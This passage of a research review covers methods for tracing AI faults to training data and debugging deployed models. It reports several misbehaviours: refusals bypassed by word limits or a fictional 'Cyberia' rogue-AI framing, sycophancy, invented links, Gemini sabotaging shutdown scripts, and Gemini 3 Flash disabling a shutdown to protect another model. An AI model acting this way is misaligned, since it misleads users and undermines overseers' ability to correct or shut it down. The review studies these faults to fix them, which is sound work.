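*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) traced a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the same request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The checkpoint from just before preference training refused both versions every time. The same pattern appeared across 120 prompts of this kind from real conversations, and it was stronger in OLMo 2 32B.

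They searched for the responsible preference pairs in five steps:

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, to which the researchers added formatting constraints. They kept the 150 prompts on which only the later checkpoint gave a harmful answer, and only when the constraint was present.
2. For each prompt, they fed the later checkpoint's harmful reply and the earlier checkpoint's refusal into the earlier checkpoint. They averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful reply's. The mean of the 150 differences is the behaviour vector.
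3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the training set, they subtracted the average activation of the rejected response from that of the accepted one.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's vector and the behaviour vector.
5. They changed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated preference training from the earlier checkpoint.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

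**score = (b · p) / (|b| × |p|)**

Here *b* is the behaviour vector and *p* is the pair's vector. In two dimensions, *b* = (3, 4) and *p* = (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the pair's labels would change *p* to (−4, −3) and the score to −0.96. A high score means the pair rewards the same change that separates the harmful replies from the refusals, and a strongly negative score means it discourages that change. The scores in OLMo 2's data ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

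As a check, Xiao and Aranguri steered the earlier checkpoint with the behaviour vector. The checkpoint then complied with harmful requests, but only those that included a formatting constraint. This suggests that the vector captured the particular fault and not a general tendency to comply with harmful requests.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an explicit or insulting request and the rejected response refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response was the refusal, even when the request was as mild as a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. The pairs therefore gave contradictory training signals. GPT-4o produced the labels by grading responses from a pool of 20 models. The highest-scoring response became the accepted one, and a random choice from the others became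 the rejected one.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful replies by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels reduced harmful replies by 78%. The researchers also looked for models in the pool of 20 that had supplied many of the suspicious responses. Dropping every pair that involved any of the four worst gave the largest reduction, 84%, but this is a much less selective change, since it would have removed more than a third of the dataset if all 20 models had appeared equally often.

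Removing the top pairs had no noticeable effect on maths or instruction following, while swapping labels slightly lowered the maths score. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

#### Would another search have worked as well?

Xiao and Aranguri ran the same experiment with two other rankings. For one, GPT-5-mini read both responses in every pair and scored the difference in toxicity. For the other, they adapted LESS, an established method for finding training examples whose gradients resemble those of the unwanted behaviour. The activation-based ranking gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, at about a tenth of the cost once the vector existed, but both alternatives did better when the smallest number of pairs was removed.

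The internal signal was therefore useful but not necessary, because a language model that reads the data can also detect a harmful answer labelled as the better one. A second prompt that also asked about formatting instructions did no better than the prompt that asked only about toxicity.

The researchers noticed the fault in user prompts, not through any of the three rankings, and needed examples of it to build the behaviour vector. They also compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped the ones that matched. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, along with training pairs that rewarded such answers. The researchers don't claim that this technique alone would have revealed the role of the word limit.

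### Searching for a concept instead of a sentence

Comparing activations ignores how training changes the weights. Influence functions, a standard gradient-based method, are meant to account for this by estimating how the model's loss on a chosen reply would change if one training example counted slightly more in training. But because the estimate depends on the reply's exact words, the method often gives high scores to examples that share only its vocabulary.

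*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) still uses gradients, but changes the target. It estimates each training example's effect on how far the activations extend in a chosen direction, such as one for an "evil" persona. In one test, a model had recommended a weapon to someone who wanted revenge, and had also mentioned identity verification and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to data about criminality and conspiracy theories.

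The full calculation is slow, but two simplifications reduce it to something close to the OLMo 2 method. If the engineer ignores the curvature of the loss and the way each activation depends on the weights, an example's influence is roughly

**v · (a_training − a_own)**

where *v* is the chosen direction, *a_training* is the activation for the training response and *a_own* is the activation for the model's own response to the same prompt. Xiao and Aranguri use the rejected response where this formula has the model's own.

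The shortcut works best when the bad data resemble the bad behaviour. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were faulty, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the "evil" behaviour most on all four datasets. The activation-based shortcuts were competitive on bad medical advice but became unreliable on mathematical mistakes, which do not resemble malicious text. In OLMo 2, the highest-ranked pairs were themselves harmful requests with detailed instructions about tone and format, so they were fairly easy for the shortcut to find.

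On a real dataset of human-written conversations, the shortcut that needs the least compute did best. It measures only how far the training response's activation extends in the chosen direction. A Qwen2 model trained on the 5% of data that this shortcut ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its "evil" score was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything. However, the score was 0.5 before fine-tuning and rose with the amount of data, so part of the benefit may have come from training on less.

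### Predicting what a dataset will teach

An engineer who already knows the fault can build a vector for it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start from the data instead and try to predict what a model will learn from it, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging. Their main test case is Dolci, the 259,922-pair preference dataset behind OLMo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 built it from heuristic preferences and a GPT model's judgements, with adjustments to discourage overly long responses.

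The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Ai2's supervised data and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They grouped latents that tend to fire together into 814 clusters, because a single latent is often too narrow to represent a behaviour. Then, before any preference training, they ran both responses in every pair through the model.

A latent scores +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The cluster's score for a pair is the average of its latents' scores. Suppose a cluster has ten latents related to refusal. If one fires only in the chosen response, six fire only in the rejected response and the other three score 0, the cluster's score is (1 − 6)/10, or −0.5.

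To find where in the dataset such preferences occur, the researchers sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the content of both responses. They ignored which response was chosen so that the groups wouldn't already contain the preferences they wanted to test for. They compared each group's average score with the average for the rest of the dataset. For example, if pairs about violent fiction average −0.3 on the refusal cluster and all other pairs average 0.05, the difference is −0.35, and preference training should make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

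Comparing a group with the rest of the data also removes general biases. For example, chosen responses may be longer, which gives every latent more chances to fire. By default, the results include only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data. Goodfire still warns users, in the notes to its public viewer for Dolci, not to read the test statistics as literal probabilities.

Another version of the search finds prompts with similar features and compares the chosen responses to them with the rejected ones. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusing only dangerous requests or also harmless requests for advice.

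Bhalla and colleagues then ran the preference training and compared the predicted changes in each cluster with the actual changes in the model's replies. The search that started from responses had an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The search that started from prompts reached only 0.58, partly because many of its groups made up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. These results are encouraging, but the replies were to prompts from Dolci itself, and the researchers measured them with the same latents. The figures don't show how often a person looking at a cluster would correctly predict the model's behavior on new prompts.

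#### Fiction as a way around refusals

The search found groups of preference pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. As predicted, the model answered more harmful requests on standard safety tests after preference training than before. It also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so the change was partly a general drop in refusals.

According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, many of the examples behind the regression present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the prompt sets up an imaginary world called "Cyberia" where ethics don't apply and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After training on such pairs, the model also tried to help when someone asked about an illegally modified handgun for a thriller. Ai2 (2026) attributes only part of the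 regression to these examples.

#### Faults that nobody would have tested for

One cluster contained fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish with the smell. The chosen responses contained the scene in detail, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. After preference training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. This fault is fairly harmless, but it shows that the method can find faults no developer would have written a test for.

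Two other findings matter more to users. The trained model gave many more links when people asked for resources on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. It also praised users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics. A general test for flattery had shown almost no change, because the problem was limited to physics.

Goodfire argues that this approach has an advantage over asking a language model to read the dataset, because that model has to guess what another model will learn. This is plausible, but Goodfire offers no direct comparison of the two methods, and it sells a platform that includes these tools. In the OLMo 2 study, a language model found many useful examples, though it had been told what to look for.

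### Changing the data or the reward

After finding an unwanted lesson, a developer can remove the examples that teach it or change how training uses them. Bhalla and colleagues tested both. Their main alternative to filtering is reward shaping, which subtracts part of the reward that comes from an unwanted concept:

**new reward = r − λs**

Here *r* is the original reward, *s* measures how strongly the response expresses the concept (using a probe, for example), and *λ* sets the size of the correction. A negative *λ* rewards the concept instead, so a developer can use the same formula to encourage refusals.

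The researchers tried to restore the lost safeguards in four Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the gain in general ability from preference training. Strengthening the correction moved the model further towards safety.

Reward shaping can make the model refuse more than it did before preference training, while filtering can only stop it from learning what the removed examples teach. So if reward shaping fixes a fault, that is only weak evidence of where the fault came from, as with strong steering.

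Other attempts were less precise. Targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually reduced tables and emojis as well. Starting from prompts, the researchers found four faults: invented links, flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction and an ability to recognise which benchmark a question came from. The best available method reduced these behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links.

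The researchers filtered out the preference pairs that matched the fan fiction, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the earlier supervised data. Preference training may have strengthened a tendency the model already had, perhaps through examples only loosely related to the fan fiction.

Filtering and the other repairs were more successful on a fault the researchers had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the training data to include goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half its replies to a set of benchmark questions. All four methods they tried made it do so less often. But the researchers had built their goblin detector from examples written for that purpose, so this was a better test of removing a known fault than of finding an unknown one.

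### When removing the examples changes little

A 2026 study by Rosser and Lee suggests that many of a model's habits don't come from any small set of training examples. They started from OLMo 3 7B after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. To save compute, they trained a small set of additional weights on a 1% sample of the supervised data, about 25,000 examples.

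They chose seven behaviours that became more common after this fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples with four families of methods. They trained probes on activations, asked Gemini 3 Flash to read each example, compared changes in activations between the original and fine-tuned models, and calculated influence functions. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

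For nearly every behaviour, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feelings", yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't stop the model from telling people their feelings were valid. Refusal was the main exception. Using a probe also seemed to reduce mentions of ethical frameworks, but the retrained model behaved as if the fine-tuning had barely worked.

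The ranking methods themselves weren't useless. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which made a model broadly misaligned. They used each method to remove half of the mixture:

| Ranking method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
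| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the examples | 97% | 0.0% |

When the bad examples were distinct and numerous, every method beat random removal. The method that used no internal signals did best, probably because risky financial advice is easy to recognise from the text.

#### Why the habits survived

Rosser and Lee think most of these behaviours were already part of an assistant persona before fine-tuning. On this view, training on almost any examples of an assistant answering questions will bring out the whole persona, including habits that don't appear in those examples.

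The paper's best evidence comes from training the model only on coding problems. The model still became more likely to present both sides of an issue and to lean liberal, but not more likely to refuse. Adding back the quarter of examples that the probe or the language model had linked to refusal made the trained model start refusing again. So refusal depended on particular examples in a way that the other habits did not.

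The explanation doesn't account for every result. In a separate test, the model also seemed to have learned in fine-tuning to tell users that their feelings are valid, but filtering failed to remove this behaviour. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers repeated the experiment from a version of OLMo 3 without midtraining, which fits the idea that midtraining had already taught part of the behaviour.

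The small fine-tuning run is also a weakness. Fine-tuning raised the share of test questions that the model answered usably from 14.5% to 49%, but the version of OLMo 3 that Ai2 published reached 98%. Some of the apparent changes in character may therefore just reflect the model getting better at staying on task.

Readers raised further objections in the comments, the most specific of which concerned bold text. Rosser and Lee had removed the bold markers from training examples and found that the model used bold in just as many answers. In a quick replication done with Claude's help, one reader found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it. The model in that replication already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, against 29% in the original study, so fine-tuning would account for much less of the bold. The reader warned that the replication might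 contain subtle errors.

Another reader suggested that the signals for a persona are spread through the whole dataset in ways no filter can recognise. This would explain the results, but the same reader wasn't sure how anyone could prove it wrong.

The authors agreed with a third objection, that their results are not evidence about pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering pretraining data was highly effective at removing medical abilities. In a related test, Ai2 had OLMo 3 "unlearn" the literary texts that had most influenced its social reasoning, and its score fell further than when it unlearned random texts from the same category. But both studies concern knowledge and abilities, which a model may need specific texts to learn, whereas it could learn a habit of tone from almost any text.

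*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also found that filtering supervised data often works poorly. It examined a Gemini model that confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits came largely from the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples. Such a trait can pass from one model to another even when no example openly displays it, so a filter has little to detect.

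#### Which faults suit this approach

The type of fault and the type of data may explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed. Xiao and Aranguri studied a loss of refusals, the clearest repair to Dolci's effects also concerned refusals, and refusal was the behaviour that filtering could change in OLMo 3. Preference data may also be easier to search than supervised data. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what is unrelated to the fault.

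The coding experiment suggests a quick check before a long search. An engineer can briefly fine-tune the model on data with no obvious connection to the fault. If the fault appears anyway, removing a few suspicious examples probably won't help.

### Scoring the OLMo cases

The OLMo 2 case meets all five criteria, but Xiao and Aranguri repaired their own retrained copies and don't report that Ai2 released a corrected model.

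The Dolci cases are slightly weaker on the first criterion. Ai2 had published the data and the OLMo 3 checkpoints from before preference training, but Bhalla and colleagues ran the preference training themselves, following Ai2's recipe, and did much of the detailed work on Llama.

| Case | In service or on its way there | Arose by itself | Internal evidence supplied or singled out the cause | Fix followed from that finding | Effect of the fix measured |
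|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a formatting constraint | Yes, a published checkpoint of OLMo 2 | Yes | Yes, it singled out the preference pairs | Yes, removing or relabelling the pairs | Yes, 63% to 78% fewer harmful replies |
| Weaker safeguards after training on Dolci | Partly, reproductions of OLMo 3's training and Llama models | Yes | Yes, for part of the regression | Yes, filtering and reward shaping | Yes, reward shaping restored refusals most consistently |
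| Invented links after training on Dolci | No, a Llama model trained for the study | Yes | Yes, it revealed the fault and the examples | Yes, a change to training | Yes, a partial reduction |
| Questionable fan fiction after training on Dolci | No, a Llama model trained for the study | Yes | Partly, similar stories also appeared in earlier data | Yes, filtering | Yes, but no reliable reduction |
| Seven habits of OLMo 3 | No, a small research version | Yes | No, except for refusal | Yes, removing the top-ranked examples | Yes, mostly no better than random removal |

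## How have well-known production failures been debugged without looking inside?

After a public failure, a developer sometimes publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and how its engineers found the cause. Five such cases at OpenAI and Anthropic between April 2025 and April 2026 show how companies usually debug a deployed model. The engineers compared affected and unaffected traffic, reversed recent changes, and searched code and training data. None of the accounts mentions examining the model's activations.

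### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

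Neither step required OpenAI to know the cause. Restoring the old version removes any fault that arrived with the update. OpenAI looked for the cause afterwards among the changes it had made. These were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

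OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so nobody outside the company knows how much each change contributed. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training and its system prompts.

According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and identified differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday to suppress it, so some of those differences may have been part of the fix.

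Before release, the update looked good in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A probe on the model's activations might have detected the sycophancy, but so might an ordinary test of its replies, which OpenAI has since decided to add.

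### Where the goblins came from

Another fault in OpenAI's models was mostly harmless but took much longer to explain. The models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not look especially alarming.

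The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI divided the traffic by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other ChatGPT responses. The prompt explained some of this, but the mentions also increased from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

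OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task was important because some tasks may earn higher rewards than others for unrelated reasons.

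That still didn't explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI tracked responses with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to those without it. Later training could then strengthen the habit, because developers reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

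This is a fuller explanation than OpenAI gave for the sycophancy, because each comparison narrowed the search. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would have been a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. Attribution might have found latents for playfulness or mythical creatures behind a particular reply, but the engineers would still have needed to find out what had strengthened those latents. They could learn that directly by comparing rewards.

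OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after the first check. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the discovery, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

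### Faults in the servers that ran Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. The weights were not at fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the three causes that Anthropic found:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
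- A misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some outputs from three models between 25 August and 2 September.
- A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, had a hidden bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. Anthropic's own checks missed the problems at first, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company identified them only after many complaints from users.

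According to the status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the earliest bug began on 5 August and became more frequent from 29 August. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had resolved two bugs, and on 12 September that it had identified the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each. The second announcement came 38 days after the first bug began, although users probably took some time to notice the bug.

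#### Why attribution would have missed these faults

Attribution explains how a model's weights turn a prompt into scores for the next token. Other software then uses those scores to choose a token. In top-k sampling, for example, it keeps the *k* highest-scoring tokens and draws one at random according to their probabilities. The compiler bug affected a faster, approximate version of this step.

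Suppose the shop's support assistant gives an English word a probability of 95% and a Russian word 0.001%, but the faulty software drops the English word from the list and happens to choose the Russian one. The customer receives a Russian word although the model computed the probabilities correctly. Latent attribution would still give an engineer a ranked list of latents for this reply, because the formula produces scores for any pair of replies. The list would show which latents made the Russian word slightly less improbable, and the engineer might spend days investigating them.

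This example has a warning sign that is easy to check. If the output keeps including words to which a reference installation of the same model gives a probability of 0.001%, the sampling software is more likely to be at fault than the weights.

Attribution would have missed the routing error for a different reason. The engineer would replay the conversation on a research machine, where the request no longer passes through the faulty router, and the problem would disappear. Comparing activations from two servers could reveal that one calculates incorrectly, but comparing their outputs is simpler and usually enough. InfoQ quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check one piece of code. Such a test could compare the fast sampling step with an exact version without running a language model.

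### Codex and the answer that ended in Korean

OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes and some gradual changes in how people used the product, but no single large cause.

The team first added a feedback command that let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers, and the team removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on and off. A small group then spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one.

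The team ruled out many of the suspected causes. It reviewed over 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens that several months of versions had sent. The only difference was two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools, which did not affect performance. Recent prompt changes and the web search option were not responsible either. But tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, so the team removed those machines. Tests also confirmed that Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation several times to free up space.

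The most instructive finding was a bug in constrained sampling, in which software restricts the tokens a model may choose, usually to enforce a format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one answer, an English explanation of some code ended in Korean. The team estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

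The symptom closely resembles Claude Opus 4.6's foreign-language replies, which probably came from faulty training data. In Codex, the model did read the unusual tokens, so its activations might have contained a trace of the problem, and an attribution graph might have led back to the first odd token. But the graph could not have shown that sampling software had put it there, and an engineer who assumed that the model had learned the behavior would have searched the training data without finding the cause.

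### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic explained a decline in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
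| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour's break | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first change worked as Anthropic intended, but users preferred better answers to faster ones. The second had a bug. After a long break, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

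Finding and confirming this bug took over a week. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. It had also passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. During the investigation, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

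The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final responses. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each line. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic calls these tests ablations, but they remove lines of the prompt rather than components of the model.

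Attribution would have been particularly unhelpful with the deleted reasoning because it scores the components that were active on the text the model received, and the missing text produced no activations. An engineer could find the gap by comparing the request that reached the model with the full conversation.

### What the post-mortems leave out

The table summarises the five cases. The times are approximate because companies rarely publish the date of the first complaint.

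| Failure | How people noticed it | Where the cause lay | Time to a fix | Internal method mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | User feedback and internal signals | Probably reward, combined with other training changes | About 5 days from the start of the release | No |
| Goblins | User complaints and a safety researcher | Reward, then probably reused training data | About 4 months to the first fix, with GPT-5.5 still affected | No |
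| Claude, August to September 2025 | User complaints | Routing, server configuration and compiler | At most 38 days | No |
| Codex | User complaints | Several, including hardware and sampling software | About 6 weeks from the first rise in complaints, with some fixes still to come | No |
| Claude Code | User complaints | Product settings, a software bug and the system prompt | About 6 to 7 weeks for all three | No |

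The last column is weak evidence about what happened inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ interpretability researchers, who may have examined these models and found nothing useful, or found something the company chose not to publish. Companies also have little reason to describe every method their engineers tried in a post-mortem for customers. Developers could explain these failures without reporting evidence from inside the models, but they may still have looked for it.

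The cases are also a skewed sample, because companies tend to explain failures that the public already knows about. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) includes a post about the goblin instruction in Codex from 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its account. By the time Anthropic explained the problems with Claude Code, several users had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Faults that only a few customers noticed, or that engineers never explained, are less likely to appear in such accounts, though examining the model's internals might help most with those faults.

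### Why Gemini seemed to resist being shut down

Google DeepMind has been more explicit about its choice of methods. In 2025, its interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes seemed to resist shutdown. The behaviour came from a staged test of the released model rather than from customer reports, but the investigation is the clearest example of specialists in model internals choosing not to examine them.

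The test came from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A model solves maths problems in a command-line environment and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, it receives notice that running the command again will shut down its machine, which would stop it from submitting its answers. Some models then sabotaged the shutdown script.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that internal methods took substantial resources to apply to a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers started with the simplest approach. They read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses and changed the prompt to test them. This worked, so they stopped there.

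When Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning about the shutdown, its reasoning always mentioned a need to finish the task or at least save its progress. It also often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. A grader found this suggestion in 33% of the failures in the original test and in 89% of the far fewer failures that remained after the warning. The researchers suspected that Gemini had two conflicting instructions and no clear way to rank them.

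Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often Gemini complied in 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
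| The same, but with the model to be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early or look at a file, so the first figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. The step from 84% to 100% also combined two changes. One was an instruction to keep requesting tasks, added because Gemini had sometimes accepted the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. Part of the improvement may have come from that instruction.

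The last row is helpful because it removes the conflict without changing the original instructions. If self-preservation alone explained Gemini's resistance, it should have resisted after finishing the maths too. The clarified prompts also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempts to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* found in a small replication on o4-mini that resistance fell from about 15% to zero, with 100 runs per version.

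But other clear prompts were less successful. One of the prompts in Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test, where they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. The order of priority was therefore not the only thing that mattered. Palisade's later *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

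A reader raised a deeper objection in the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. A model might resist shutdown because it infers that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, unless an explicit instruction outweighs that reason. On this view, the clarified prompt overrode the reasoning but did not show that it was absent. Changing the behavior by steering would not show that either.

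One of the researchers agreed that clarifying the instructions was "a sticking plaster, not a universal remedy", but said the purpose was to find out what had a large effect in this particular test. The researcher added that the result made the test a poor way to detect a general drive for self-preservation, and this narrower conclusion is well supported. Another reader suggested looking for an "avoid shutdown" direction in a model's activations and checking whether different prompts changed its strength. This could add evidence about the mechanism, but the direction would also need a causal test.

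Later studies give mixed support to the explanation based on wording. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that another Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. Such language was also very rare in the prompts that businesses use. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz left such language out of their own tests, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another model it had worked well with.

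## Does internal evidence explain failures better than transcripts and prompt tests?

Google DeepMind's researchers explained much of Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown by editing the prompt, so they never learned whether examining its activations would have explained more. One investigation can't show whether internal evidence generally explains failures better. A fair comparison needs many failures, each studied by one investigator with internal tools and another without them.

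### A test on faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind through Anthropic's fellowship programme. All four authors had worked on tools that the study tested, and three had helped develop natural language autoencoders (NLAs), so they had little reason to hope for a negative result.

Their automated procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), is based on the idea that a good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. If the support assistant answers in Russian because of the words "I travel on Friday", then changing those words should bring back English, and changing the customer's name should not.

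CHIVE has four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model uses to decide whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what drives the behaviour. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and the agent compares the rates.
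4. A judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

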